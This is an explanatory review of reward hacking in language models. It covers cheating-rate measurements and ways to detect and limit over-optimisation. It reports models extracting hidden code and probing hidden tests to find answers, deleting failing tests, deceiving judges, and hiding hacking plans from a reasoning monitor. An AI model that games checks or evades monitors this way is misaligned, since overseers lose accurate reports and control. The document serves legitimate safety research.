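People outside a company rarely see the rewards it uses in training, but they can give its models tasks with loopholes and see how they behave. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, does this partly by accident. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests.

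The estimate depends almost entirely on what the evaluator does with those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting the cheating attempts as failures is METR's standard practice, but it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

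Comparing models requires scenarios designed to elicit cheating. One of the 17 benchmarks on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often models cheat while carrying out ordinary tasks. It covered 20 models in early December 2026. Each figure is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios that the company keeps private so that developers can't train on them. The rates for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a report by Fakti, a Bulgarian news site, and the rest come from the tracker itself.

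| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Google's models vary nearly as widely as all the models in the table, so the developer is a poor guide to how often a model cheats.

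The rates also depend on the scenarios. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats' on tasks* reports that on CheatBench, a similar test from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11% and Grok 78%. Claude's rate was well below Grok's on both tests, but neither test gives a rate that would hold for other work. An average can also hide frequent cheating on one scenario, since a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on that scenario and never on the other 24 would score 0.8%.

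Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. That is a reason not to assume that the model cheats in only 0.8% of real tasks, though it doesn't show that awareness lowered the model's rate on the tracker.

In these scenarios, as with learned rewards, a model can satisfy a check without achieving the goal behind it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that models that cheated could tell that users wouldn't want this, and disavowed such strategies when asked. So misunderstanding the task doesn't explain many of these cases.

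In other ways, the scenarios differ from over-optimisation of a reward model. The loophole is usually in a test or its software, whereas a reward model's errors are in its judgement of quality. More importantly, nobody trains the model against the scenario's score. A rate of 62.8% measures a tendency the model already had, and does not show whether quality rose and then fell during its training.

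Released models' tendency to hack rewards may well come from training. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, argues that when a model cheats successfully during training, the reward reinforces the habit. But released models differ in size, data, training and safeguards, and outsiders can't vary these one at a time. Capability doesn't explain the differences in hacking in any simple way either, since Rogero calls the evidence mixed on whether more capable models hack more often.

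### Pupils near a pass mark

Governments and employers used tiered scores long before developers trained language models on them. Economists have studied how people respond to these scores. Reforms sometimes change only the scoring, which makes its effects easier to isolate.

In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied Chicago schools that were held to account for how many pupils reached a proficiency standard. Among pupils whose scores had been similar a few years earlier, they compared those who took a test before it carried consequences for schools with those who took it afterwards. Scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the weakest, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. The pattern appeared after both a district reform in 1996 and a national law that took effect in 2002. The results suggest that teachers shifted their attention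 when the standard changed.

A simple calculation shows why a pass mark has this effect. Suppose luck on the day shifts each pupil's score by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1, and extra teaching raises a pupil's expected score by 0.2. The table gives the gain in the school's average reward per pupil under three schemes. In the first, the school earns 100 reward points for each pupil who reaches a single pass mark. In the second, there are three marks, 2 test points apart, and the school earns 100 reward points for each mark a pupil reaches. In the third, for each pupil, the school earns one reward point for every 1% of comparable pupils elsewhere whom that pupil beats.

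| Pupil's expected score | One pass mark | Three marks | Rank among comparable pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 below the middle mark | 1.3 | 9.2 | 5.6 |
| 0.1 below | 8.0 | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| 2 above | 0.9 | 8.8 | 5.6 |
| 4 above | 0.0 | 0.9 | 5.6 |

With one mark, a school gains six times as much reward for teaching a pupil just below the mark as for giving the same teaching to a pupil far below it. Adding two more marks makes the rewards in the first three rows nearly equal. The reward still fades above the highest mark, and a school gains almost nothing by helping a pupil who is already sure to pass it.

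A policy trained with GRPO on pass-or-fail scores likewise learns little from prompts that it almost always fails or almost always passes, and more score levels help it learn from a wider range of prompts. This benefit is different from resistance to gaming, on which the Chicago study offers little evidence. The study measured gains on the same tests that were used to judge the schools, so some of the gains may reflect coaching for the test instead of better reading or mathematics.

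### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

An organisation that records its own results can meet a target by changing the record. England's health service required ambulance trusts, the regional bodies that run ambulances, to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured is What Matters*, report that once this target counted towards the trusts' published ratings, reported performance improved sharply. In some trusts, however, the recorded response times bunched just under eight minutes, with abruptly fewer calls recorded just above it.

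A patient's chances decline gradually with every minute of delay, so there is no medical reason for response times to bunch just below eight minutes. The bunching could have arisen in three ways. Crews may have hurried to calls that would otherwise have taken nine minutes, which helps patients. They may have taken longer over calls they could have reached in five, which harms patients but doesn't count against the trust under the target. Or staff may have recorded nine minutes as less than eight. Bevan and Hood report that some trusts did "correct" their times in this way. They also report that trusts differed widely in which calls they classed as life-threatening, and changing the classification can improve the figure without faster responses.

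The timing makes it likely that the ratings changed behaviour. How much patients benefited is much less certain, since nobody systematically audited the records. Bevan and Hood don't claim that the improvement was all false.

They also describe a threshold effect. A target pushes those below it to do better, but gives those above it a reason to let their performance slip towards the required level, because exceeding the target takes more effort and earns no extra credit.

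This part of the human evidence applies to language models only in some circumstances. A crew that drives faster than the target requires makes an effort it would rather save. A policy has no such preference, so giving the same top score to every answer above a threshold does not in itself push it towards the worst answers that still qualify. But if the reward also includes a bonus for something that competes with quality, such as brevity or a friendly tone, the policy can gain that bonus by giving up quality above the threshold. Falsified times have a closer parallel in answers that persuade a judge they meet a criterion when they don't.

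### Pay by percentile

*Pay for Percentile* (Barlevy and Neal, 2012) proposes a teacher pay scheme with no thresholds. The scheme compares each pupil with pupils elsewhere who began the year at the same level, and pays the teacher according to the share of them that her pupil outperforms. A pupil who finishes ahead of 55 of 100 such peers adds 0.55 to the teacher's total. In the simple model, extra teaching raises a pupil's chance of beating a given peer from 50% to 55.6% whatever the pupil's starting level (last column of the table), so the teacher gains equally from giving it to any pupil.

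The scheme uses only the order of pupils' results, so examiners don't have to keep scores comparable from year to year. They can change the test's format and questions to make coaching on old papers less useful. Barlevy and Neal prove that, under their assumptions, the right level of prizes leads teachers to put the socially best amount of effort into every pupil. The assumptions are demanding. For instance, teachers must not collude to hold back effort, and the test must measure what pupils should be learning. The result is theoretical and includes no trial in schools.

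GRPO already does something similar when it compares a policy's answer with the policy's other answers to the same prompt, which all have the same starting point. In both cases, ranking removes the distortion caused by where a threshold sits, but if the test rewards the wrong thing, the ranking does too, at every level. Ranking also restores distinctions between equally good answers that a tier would have removed.

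## Tests of ways to detect over-optimisation

A developer who can't remove every error from a score may still be able to notice when a policy starts to exploit the remaining ones. Some checks need only the reward model or judge, so the developer can run them before training the policy. With others, the developer monitors the policy during training to find when to stop.

### Accuracy before training

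The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, which is how often it gives the better of two answers the higher score. Accuracy doesn't measure where on the scale the mistakes fall, although mistakes near the top do the most damage. It also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. In the setting of *Chasing the Tail*, a perfect ranking gives a win rate of 0.90 at β = 0.1. Dividing every score by 10 leaves accuracy at 100% but has the same effect as raising β to 1, which lowers the win rate to 0.58.

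In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compare ordinary reward models with their own design, InfoRM. For each of four language models, they trained both kinds of reward model on the same human preferences. They then trained a policy against each reward model, without a KL penalty, and had GPT-4 compare the two policies' answers to requests for help. The table lists the ordinary model's accuracy first and InfoRM's second. RewardBench is a public benchmark whose pairs come from different sources than the training data.

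| Language model | Accuracy on pairs like the training data | Accuracy on RewardBench | InfoRM's policy wins | InfoRM's policy loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 73.6%, 73.7% | 64.9%, 68.7% | 58.5% | 13.9% |
| Llama3-8B | 73.4%, 73.6% | 68.9%, 71.2% | 40.5% | 20.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.7%, 73.6% | 70.0%, 72.1% | 75.5% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.7%, 74.4% | 77.3%, 78.5% | 71.1% | 13.4% |

Accuracy on familiar pairs barely predicted which reward model would train the better policy. InfoRM scored higher on RewardBench and three other benchmarks in all four comparisons, but the size of its lead poorly predicted how decisively its policy would win. With Qwen2.5-7B, InfoRM had its smallest lead on RewardBench but one of its most decisive wins.

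Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues measured how closely judges that mark rubrics agreed with the study's panel. They then trained policies with two of these judges, and the more accurate judge produced the better policy. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, however, the judge with the closest agreement still led to over-optimisation.

Overall agreement also doesn't distinguish false credit from false rejections. In medicine, GPT-5-mini agreed with the panel slightly more often than GPT-OSS-20B did (91.0% against 90.4%), but it wrongly credited 7.7% of criteria, compared with 5.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. Another candidate, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrongly credited 37.1% and wrongly rejected only 1.0%. A policy can exploit false credit but gains nothing from false rejections, so the rate of false credit is probably the more useful figure. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies with only two of the candidates,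 too few to test this.

All these tests use a fixed set of answers, which may not include the kinds of answer that training will discover.

### The policy's answers with and without the rubric

Computing Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate requires three expensive judges at every checkpoint. They also propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalisation gap, which uses no judge and measures how much the policy's behaviour changes when it is given the rubric.

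At each checkpoint, the researchers put the rubric into the policy's instructions and have it write 10 answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each answer, once with the rubric in view and once with only the prompt:

gap = average of [ℓ(answer, given the prompt) − ℓ(answer, given the prompt and rubric)]

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of one). If the tokens of an answer have a typical probability of 0.50 with the rubric in view and 0.40 without it, the gap is log(0.40/0.50), or −0.22. The gap is normally negative, and its size estimates the KL divergence per token between answering with the rubric and answering without it. The gap rises towards zero as the policy learns to answer without the rubric the way it would with it.

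In the four main runs, the gap and the panel's score had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 over training. Two curves that both rise early will correlate well anyway, so the timing of the peak is a stricter test. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weak judge, the gap peaked in mid-training, unlike the judge's own score, and then levelled off or reversed.

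The signal also worked on larger policies trained with the weak medical judge. The gap and the panel score peaked at the same step for the policies with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the gap peaked 75 steps earlier for the 32-billion-parameter policy. Stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% in panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the peak of the judge's score. The choice of stopping point therefore made only a small difference in these runs.

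Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel mark the rubric-aware answers from the weak-judge runs, and ruled out the possibility that the gap closed because those answers got worse. In medicine, these answers scored between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 when it could see the rubric, about twice the trained policy's best score without it. Longer answers don't explain the result either, because answers grew most with the weak judge, and the gap stopped closing in those runs.

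The method needs a rubric, access to the policy's probabilities and 3,000 fresh answers per checkpoint. It raised no obvious false alarm in the two runs with the strong judge, where the gap kept closing until near the end, but two runs are a small sample. A developer also can't recognise a peak until training has gone past it.

A more serious weakness is that relying on the gap assumes that following the rubric is the goal. The gap kept closing in the medical run with the strong judge, even though the panel preferred the untrained model when it judged without the rubric. The gap can reveal that a policy is fooling the judge, but it probably can't detect problems that the rubric leaves out.

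### Outliers in a compressed representation

InfoRM looks for answers unlike those the model gave before reinforcement learning. An ordinary reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and calculates the score from that. InfoRM adds some random noise to a compressed version of the list and calculates the score from the result. In training, it minimises

Bradley–Terry loss + b · KL(compressed representation ‖ standard normal distribution)

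where b sets the strength of the compression. Every detail of the answer that the representation preserves adds to the second term, so the model tends to keep only details that help predict people's choices. Length could survive this filter, since it does help predict them, but Miao and colleagues report that policies trained against InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than those trained against ordinary reward models.

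To look for outliers, the researchers first record the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the representations of the starting model's answers. For a new answer with representation s, they calculate the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

which measures distance relative to how much the starting answers vary in each direction. Suppose the representation has two uncorrelated dimensions, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A shift of 0.5 in the first gives a distance of 0.5, but the same shift in the second gives 5.

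If the starting answers follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per dimension. The method flags an answer as an outlier if a distance that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. In two dimensions the threshold is a distance of 3.03, so only the shift in the second dimension counts as an outlier. The method measures reward hacking by the share of the policy's answers that are outliers.

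Miao and colleagues tested the idea on the same four language models and 15 datasets. Answers that GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking consistently lay far from the starting answers, while other answers from the same policies stayed close to them. The share of outliers was low early in training and later rose sharply in runs with ordinary reward models. Win rates in those runs also fell late in training. The researchers recommend using the measure to decide when to stop training and which training settings to use.

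The method needs an InfoRM reward model, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation did not reliably indicate hacking. It also needs a sample of the starting model's answers. The 1% threshold sets a nominal false-alarm rate, but the true rate may be higher because the researchers discard the most extreme starting answers to make the distribution closer to normal. This reduces the estimated spread, so ordinary answers look more unusual.

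GPT-4's labels are also a limited test. Its instructions described known faults such as excessive caution, straying from the question and repetition, so the experiment provides little evidence about new kinds of hacking. GPT-4 also judged the win rates. Unusual answers aren't necessarily bad, since a policy that had learned to give much better answers might also produce ones unlike those it started with. A trick that InfoRM couldn't distinguish from an ordinary good answer would go undetected.

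### Training a hacker and an auditor

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, produce examples of hacking deliberately and train a detector on them. One language model, the hacker, learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model. A small network, the auditor, reads the reward model's internal representation of each answer and estimates the probability A that the answer is genuine. The hacker's reward is

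proxy score + λ · log A − penalty for drifting from its starting point

where λ sets how much it gains by escaping detection. The auditor keeps learning from the hacker's new answers, and a store of exploits that it previously missed stops it from forgetting old ones.

Some of the hacker's high-scoring answers are not exploits, so the researchers select examples using a suspicion score, S = (1 − C) · G. G is the amount by which the answer's proxy score exceeds that of the human-preferred answer, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. C measures whether the hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in the same direction, within the representation, as the preferred answer does. If the rejected, preferred and hacker's answers score 1, 2 and 4, then G is 2. Suspicion is then 1.6 if C is 0.2, but zero if C is 1, because the answer then appears to be a better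 version of what people preferred.

The researchers tested the auditor on sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), needless length, and cheating on coding tests. They used 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with proxy scores above 0.85. The reward model's scores averaged 0.91 for the genuine answers and 0.89 for the exploits, so they barely distinguished the two groups. The averages were 0.78 and 0.34 for GPT-4, which read the text, and 0.89 and 0.21 for the auditor.

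The reported false-positive rates were 4.4% to 6.8%, and the false-negative rates were 5.2% to 8.6%, on a test set in which half of the answers were exploits. When exploits are rarer, a larger share of the auditor's alarms is false. If only 5% of a policy's answers were sycophantic exploits, about 59% of the alarms would be false at the rates reported for sycophancy.

The paper's figures also conflict. Elsewhere it reports an average AUC (the chance that the auditor ranks a random genuine answer above a random exploit) of 0.82, but the error rates imply an AUC of at least 0.88, so the two results can't come from the same test. The auditor may also have partly learned to recognise who wrote an answer, because the genuine examples came from the preference dataset and the exploits from the hacker. A test on genuine and exploitative answers from the same policy would settle this.

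Detectors for sycophancy also worked well on length, and vice versa, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer between either of these and code cheating was weaker, with AUCs of only 0.55 to 0.62, where guessing gives 0.50. When a model was rewarded only for cheating at coding, its rate of sycophancy also rose, from 36.2% to 58.7%.

### Using the auditor to reduce rewards

Beigi and colleagues then freeze the auditor and train a new policy on the gated reward

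proxy score · A^γ

where γ controls the severity. With γ = 2, an answer with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%. The rule only makes sense if scores are positive, since shrinking a negative reward towards zero would make a suspicious answer more attractive. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so a developer would need to rescale the scores first.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The fourth column shows the results when the researchers used the hacker's answers to retrain the reward model instead of training an auditor.

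| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | PPO | PPO with KL penalty | Retrained reward model | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 261 | 184 | 157 |
| Cheating on code | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Code passing hidden tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

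Gating reduced all three kinds of gaming more than any other method tested, and barely lowered helpfulness. An earlier version of InfoRM, tested as a reward model rather than a detector, reduced sycophancy to 43.7% and code cheating to 36.1%, but the policy trained with it scored only 65.2 for helpfulness. Beigi and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other models and found similar results.

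The evidence that gating protects against unfamiliar exploits is weaker. An auditor trained on sycophancy reduced code cheating from 61.3% to 48.2%, but an ordinary KL penalty reduced it to 47.9% in a nearly identical set-up. Since the auditor could barely recognise code cheating, some of the improvement may have come from a weaker reward.

Limiting the score would not have been enough in this study, because most of the high-scoring answers were exploits. In the researchers' sample, exploits made up 74 of the 106 sycophancy answers that scored above 0.85, 109 of the 119 length answers and 303 of the 305 code answers. A top tier starting at that score would have given all of these exploits full marks.

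The method requires a fixed reward model with accessible internals and an extra round of reinforcement learning to train the hacker. The severity, γ, also needs tuning, as the best value was 2 for sycophancy and length but 3 for code, and higher values began to suppress good answers. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the auditor may miss faults that come from the preference data itself, because exploiting them can look just like what people preferred.

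### Stopping when evaluation scores fall

A simpler approach is to test the policy regularly on something other than the reward and stop training when the results get worse. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for cloud platforms that train models for many customers on shared computers. Its rule ends a reinforcement-learning job after the job's evaluation score falls twice in a row, and keeps the best saved version of the model.

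The rule's reported precision is 98.3%, meaning that 98.3% of the jobs it stopped were over-optimising. It caught 99.3% of all over-optimising jobs. These figures come entirely from simulated jobs with artificial score curves. In 60% of the simulated reinforcement-learning jobs, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined. In the other 40%, it kept rising, apart from noise, until the end.

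| Rule | Precision | Over-optimising jobs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two successive falls in evaluation score | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Stop every reinforcement-learning job at 65% of its length | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

The false-alarm rates include training jobs that don't use reinforcement learning. A rule that stops every reinforcement-learning job has a false-alarm rate of 64.5%, so reinforcement-learning jobs make up about that share of the jobs that weren't over-optimising. If all of EvalStop's false alarms occurred among these reinforcement-learning jobs, its false-alarm rate for them would be about 2.3%.

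Noisier evaluations made the rule less reliable. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, precision fell to 91.3% and the rule caught 88.9% of over-optimising jobs. At 0.12, precision was 81.1% and the rule caught 69.6% of them. Precision also depends on how common over-optimisation is, and fell to 89.1% when only 20% of reinforcement-learning jobs over-optimised.

The simulation leaves out healthy jobs whose quality levels off, as the panel's scores did in Mahmoud and colleagues' science run with the weak judge. On a plateau with independent noise, three successive scores have a one in six chance of falling twice. Over six evaluations, noise alone would trigger a stop about half the time. Stopping there would do little harm to the policy, but the diagnosis of over-optimisation would be wrong.

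Frequent evaluation helps, but the extra evaluations use resources. Stopping early saved 9.9% of the planned computing when evaluations came after every 15% of the job, and 24.1% when they came after every 5%. The researchers say the main test still missing is to replay the stopping rule on records of real training runs.

Even a perfect version of the rule could only be as reliable as the evaluation. It would not have stopped Liu and colleagues' training of policies with distilled reasoning judges, because the gold judge kept giving the policies higher scores as they learned to deceive it.

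### When the detector becomes a target

A detector also produces a score, so using it in training can teach the policy to score well on the detector without doing what the developer wants. The survey by Wang and colleagues raises this objection to training-time measures in general, including those used for early stopping. It cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) on coding tasks, in which a monitor that read a model's written reasoning caught more hacking than one that saw only its actions. When the researchers added the reasoning monitor to the training signal, models could learn to keep hacking while leaving their plans to hack out of the reasoning.

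The self-internalisation gap would be especially easy to game. A policy rewarded for closing the gap could ignore the rubric when shown it, which would bring the gap to zero without improving its answers. Mahmoud and colleagues found no sign of this, but they used the gap only to observe training.

Beigi and colleagues reply that their auditor has already faced a hacker trained to evade it, so it should withstand the milder pressure of ordinary training. In their experiments, true performance kept improving or stayed in step with the proxy score. They criticise retraining the reward model as a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around. The same criticism applies to their own method, because multiplying a frozen reward model's score by a frozen auditor's output gives another fixed proxy score. A policy that is trained for longer, or is more capable than the hacker, could find answers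 that both models overrate.

Miao and colleagues also trained against their detector by subtracting a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance from the reward. The share of outliers stayed low, but this is weak evidence that the penalty prevented over-optimisation, because training directly reduces the distance. In a more independent check, GPT-4 compared responses from the policy trained with this penalty and the one trained on InfoRM alone. It chose the penalised policy's responses 1.8 to 2.4 times as often on prompts that test harmlessness, but only 1.1 to 1.6 times as often on requests for help.

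Wang and colleagues describe another approach, which rewards honesty separately from success. After finishing a task, the model writes a report on its own conduct, and the reward for an honest report doesn't depend on the task score. The model therefore loses no reward by admitting to a hack, but the method still needs a way to judge whether the report is honest.

A developer can also keep the detector out of the reward and use it only to decide when to stop, so that training never rewards the policy for fooling it. Choosing the highest-scoring of 20 saved versions still favours one that the detector happens to overrate, but this selection pressure is far weaker than that of thousands of training steps. The pressure builds up if the developer reuses the detector to choose settings for successive runs.

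## Tests of ways to limit over-optimisation

Developers can limit over-optimisation by restraining the search for high scores or by improving the scoring. Restraints leave the scoring errors in place but limit how far the policy can exploit them. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, which in Gao and colleagues' experiments improved the gold score no more than stopping early did. Quantilisers and capped rewards are also restraints. InfoRM and reward gating are meant to improve the scoring, as are most of the methods for rubrics.

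### Chi-squared penalties

*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, proposes replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence. Both use the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the base model. KL averages the logarithm of this ratio over the policy's answers, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. Suppose the policy gives a particular reply 1% of the time and the base model gives it once in a billion times. The ratio is 10 million and its natural logarithm is about 16, so the reply adds about 0.16 to the KL divergence but 100,000 to the chi-squared divergence.

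A short argument shows why this helps. Measure quality and proxy score in standard deviations of the base model's answers, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The proxy score is then ρ times the quality plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with quality and has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the average of any quantity by more than its standard deviation times √χ². The remainder can therefore account for only part of a large gain in proxy score, and

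gain in quality ≥ (gain in proxy score − √(1 − ρ²) · √χ²) / ρ

With a correlation of 0.9 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the remainder can contribute at most 0.44 standard deviations, so if the proxy score has risen by 0.8, quality must have risen by at least 0.40.

KL gives no such guarantee when errors are heavy-tailed. In the earlier example, where the chance of a score above x was 1/x³, a policy could raise its average score by 15 points at a KL divergence of 0.0024 nats. By the same inequality, that gain requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 300 for any policy. This protection disappears if the errors have infinite variance, as they do when the chance of exceeding x is 1/x². It also gives little protection against errors that are common among the base model's answers, because a policy can exploit those without moving far from the base model.

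The chi-squared penalty also changes how the best policy depends on the score. The KL-penalised optimum multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Under a chi-squared penalty, the factor is (r − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative, so it grows only linearly. Here λ is set so that the probabilities sum to one. For the four replies to the man with chest pain, average quality peaked at 0.70 under a KL penalty but peaks at 0.90 under a chi-squared penalty, when the policy gives the sound reply 90% of the time and the padded one 10%. With a still weaker penalty, quality again falls to zero, so the developer still has to find the right strength.

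For tasks with many steps, *Correlated Proxies* applies the penalty to occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. Suppose a coding agent works in 100 steps, and the base model deletes the failing tests at the first step in one run out of 100. A new policy always deletes them, then acts as the base model would in the same situation. Because only the first choice differs, the KL divergence between the two policies' choices averages 0.046 nats per step. But the new policy spends the rest of the run in situations that the base model reaches 1% of the time, so the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures is 99. For a single answer to a prompt, the occupancy measure is the distribution of answers.

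A developer can get the effect of a chi-squared penalty without any training. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) builds on a method by Huang and colleagues that draws answers from the base model and accepts each with a probability proportional to (r − λ)/β. The paper restates a lower bound for methods of this kind. In the worst case, they fall short of a chosen target policy by at least ¼ · ε · √C, where ε is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the base model's answers and C is one plus the target's chi-squared divergence. For an ε of 0.35 and a C of 2, the bound is 0.12. With enough draws, Huang and colleagues' method matches this bound up to a constant factor, and drawing more answers doesn't weaken the guarantee. The shortfall of plain best-of-n, by contrast, can grow roughly as √n.

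Jain and colleagues also add random noise to the scores, to protect the people whose preferences trained the reward model. They tested two language models and four reward models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Best-of-n got worse beyond a certain number of draws, but their chi-squared method did not. Because the noise also limits over-optimisation, the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the chi-squared rule.

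### Hedged best-of-n

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, hedge best-of-n by picking at random, with better odds for higher scores. Their main method, soft best-of-n, draws n answers and chooses each with a probability proportional to e^(λu), where u is its score. At λ = 0 the choice is purely random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. (λ is the inverse of what physicists call a temperature.)

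To set λ, they first replace each proxy score with its rank among the base model's answers, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Suppose three answers have ranks of 0.5, 0.9 and 1. With λ = 5, soft best-of-n picks them 5%, 36% and 59% of the time. Using ranks also removes heavy tails, since even an extremely high score can't rank above 1.

The developer then needs a sample of answers with both proxy and gold scores. An algorithm called HedgeTune uses it to find the λ at which the gold score stops rising. Raising λ slightly shifts the choice towards higher-ranked answers. This helps as long as rank and gold score have a positive covariance among the answers that soft best-of-n is likely to pick, so the best setting is where that covariance, averaged over many draws of n answers, reaches zero. HedgeTune can also choose n for ordinary best-of-n, by solving

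∫ g(u) · (1 + n log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and g(u) is the average gold score of answers at rank u.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the gold score changes direction at most once as selection tightens. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded, non-negative measure of quality, which is too general. Suppose answers ranked between 0.5 and 0.9 by the proxy are good, as are those in the top thousandth, and all others are bad. The chance that best-of-n returns a good answer is then 40% with one draw, 61% with three, 5% with 50 and 63% with 1,000. An algorithm that looks for a single turning point could settle on the worst value of n. For best-of-n, the theorem holds if quality changes direction at most once as rank rises, which covers the usual case of a proxy that fails only at the very top. A developer who has the gold scores can easily check for extra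 turning points by plotting the whole curve.

Khalaf and colleagues tested that usual case with 60,000 answers to one prompt. They used a reward model's score as the proxy and set the gold score equal to it, except among the top few per cent of answers, where they made the gold score fall as the proxy rose. When the proxy was wrong on only the top 5%, tuned soft selection achieved a gold score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50 onwards.

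This comparison holds n fixed, which favours the method, because a developer with gold scores could draw fewer answers instead. A second experiment reused the data from Coste and colleagues' study, with 12,600 answers to each prompt and a 7B reward model as the gold score. Soft selection reached the peak gold score and avoided the decline that followed, though tuning n also reduced the decline. Soft selection is therefore useful mainly because it lets a developer use a large n without that decline. Where the proxy and gold scores conflicted from the start, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

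Jain and colleagues prove that as n grows, the answers from soft selection approach the distribution that a KL penalty would produce. The best λ in their analysis depends on the reward model's error and on C, neither of which a developer normally knows. Their guarantee also needs n to be on the order of 10,000 in one typical case. In their tests, soft selection kept improving with more draws, though these tests again used noise chosen for privacy.

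### Ensembles of reward models

In 2023, Coste and colleagues tried to improve the score by combining the outputs of several reward models. Each ensemble had five models, trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds, which determined the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training data. They combined the scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. The table applies these three rules to two invented answers.

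| Answer | Scores from the five reward models | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Padded | 4, 4, 3, 3, −1 | 2.6 | −1 | 0.9 |

The average still prefers the padded answer, because four members overrate it. The other two rules need only one dissenting member to reject it.

With best-of-n and up to 12,500 draws, all three rules gave better final gold scores than a single reward model. The improvement was about 30% when the training labels were clean. When a quarter of the labels were reversed, it was up to 75% according to the body of the paper and 70% in the abstract. These figures compare scores at the end of optimisation, so they include the decline that the ensembles avoided. The lowest-score and variance rules showed no over-optimisation, but the plain average over-optimised with noisy labels.

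Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, with β = 0.01, prevented it without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered the gold score considerably. This result complicates the view that a KL penalty only acts like early stopping, because a weak penalty worked well when combined with the cautious rules.

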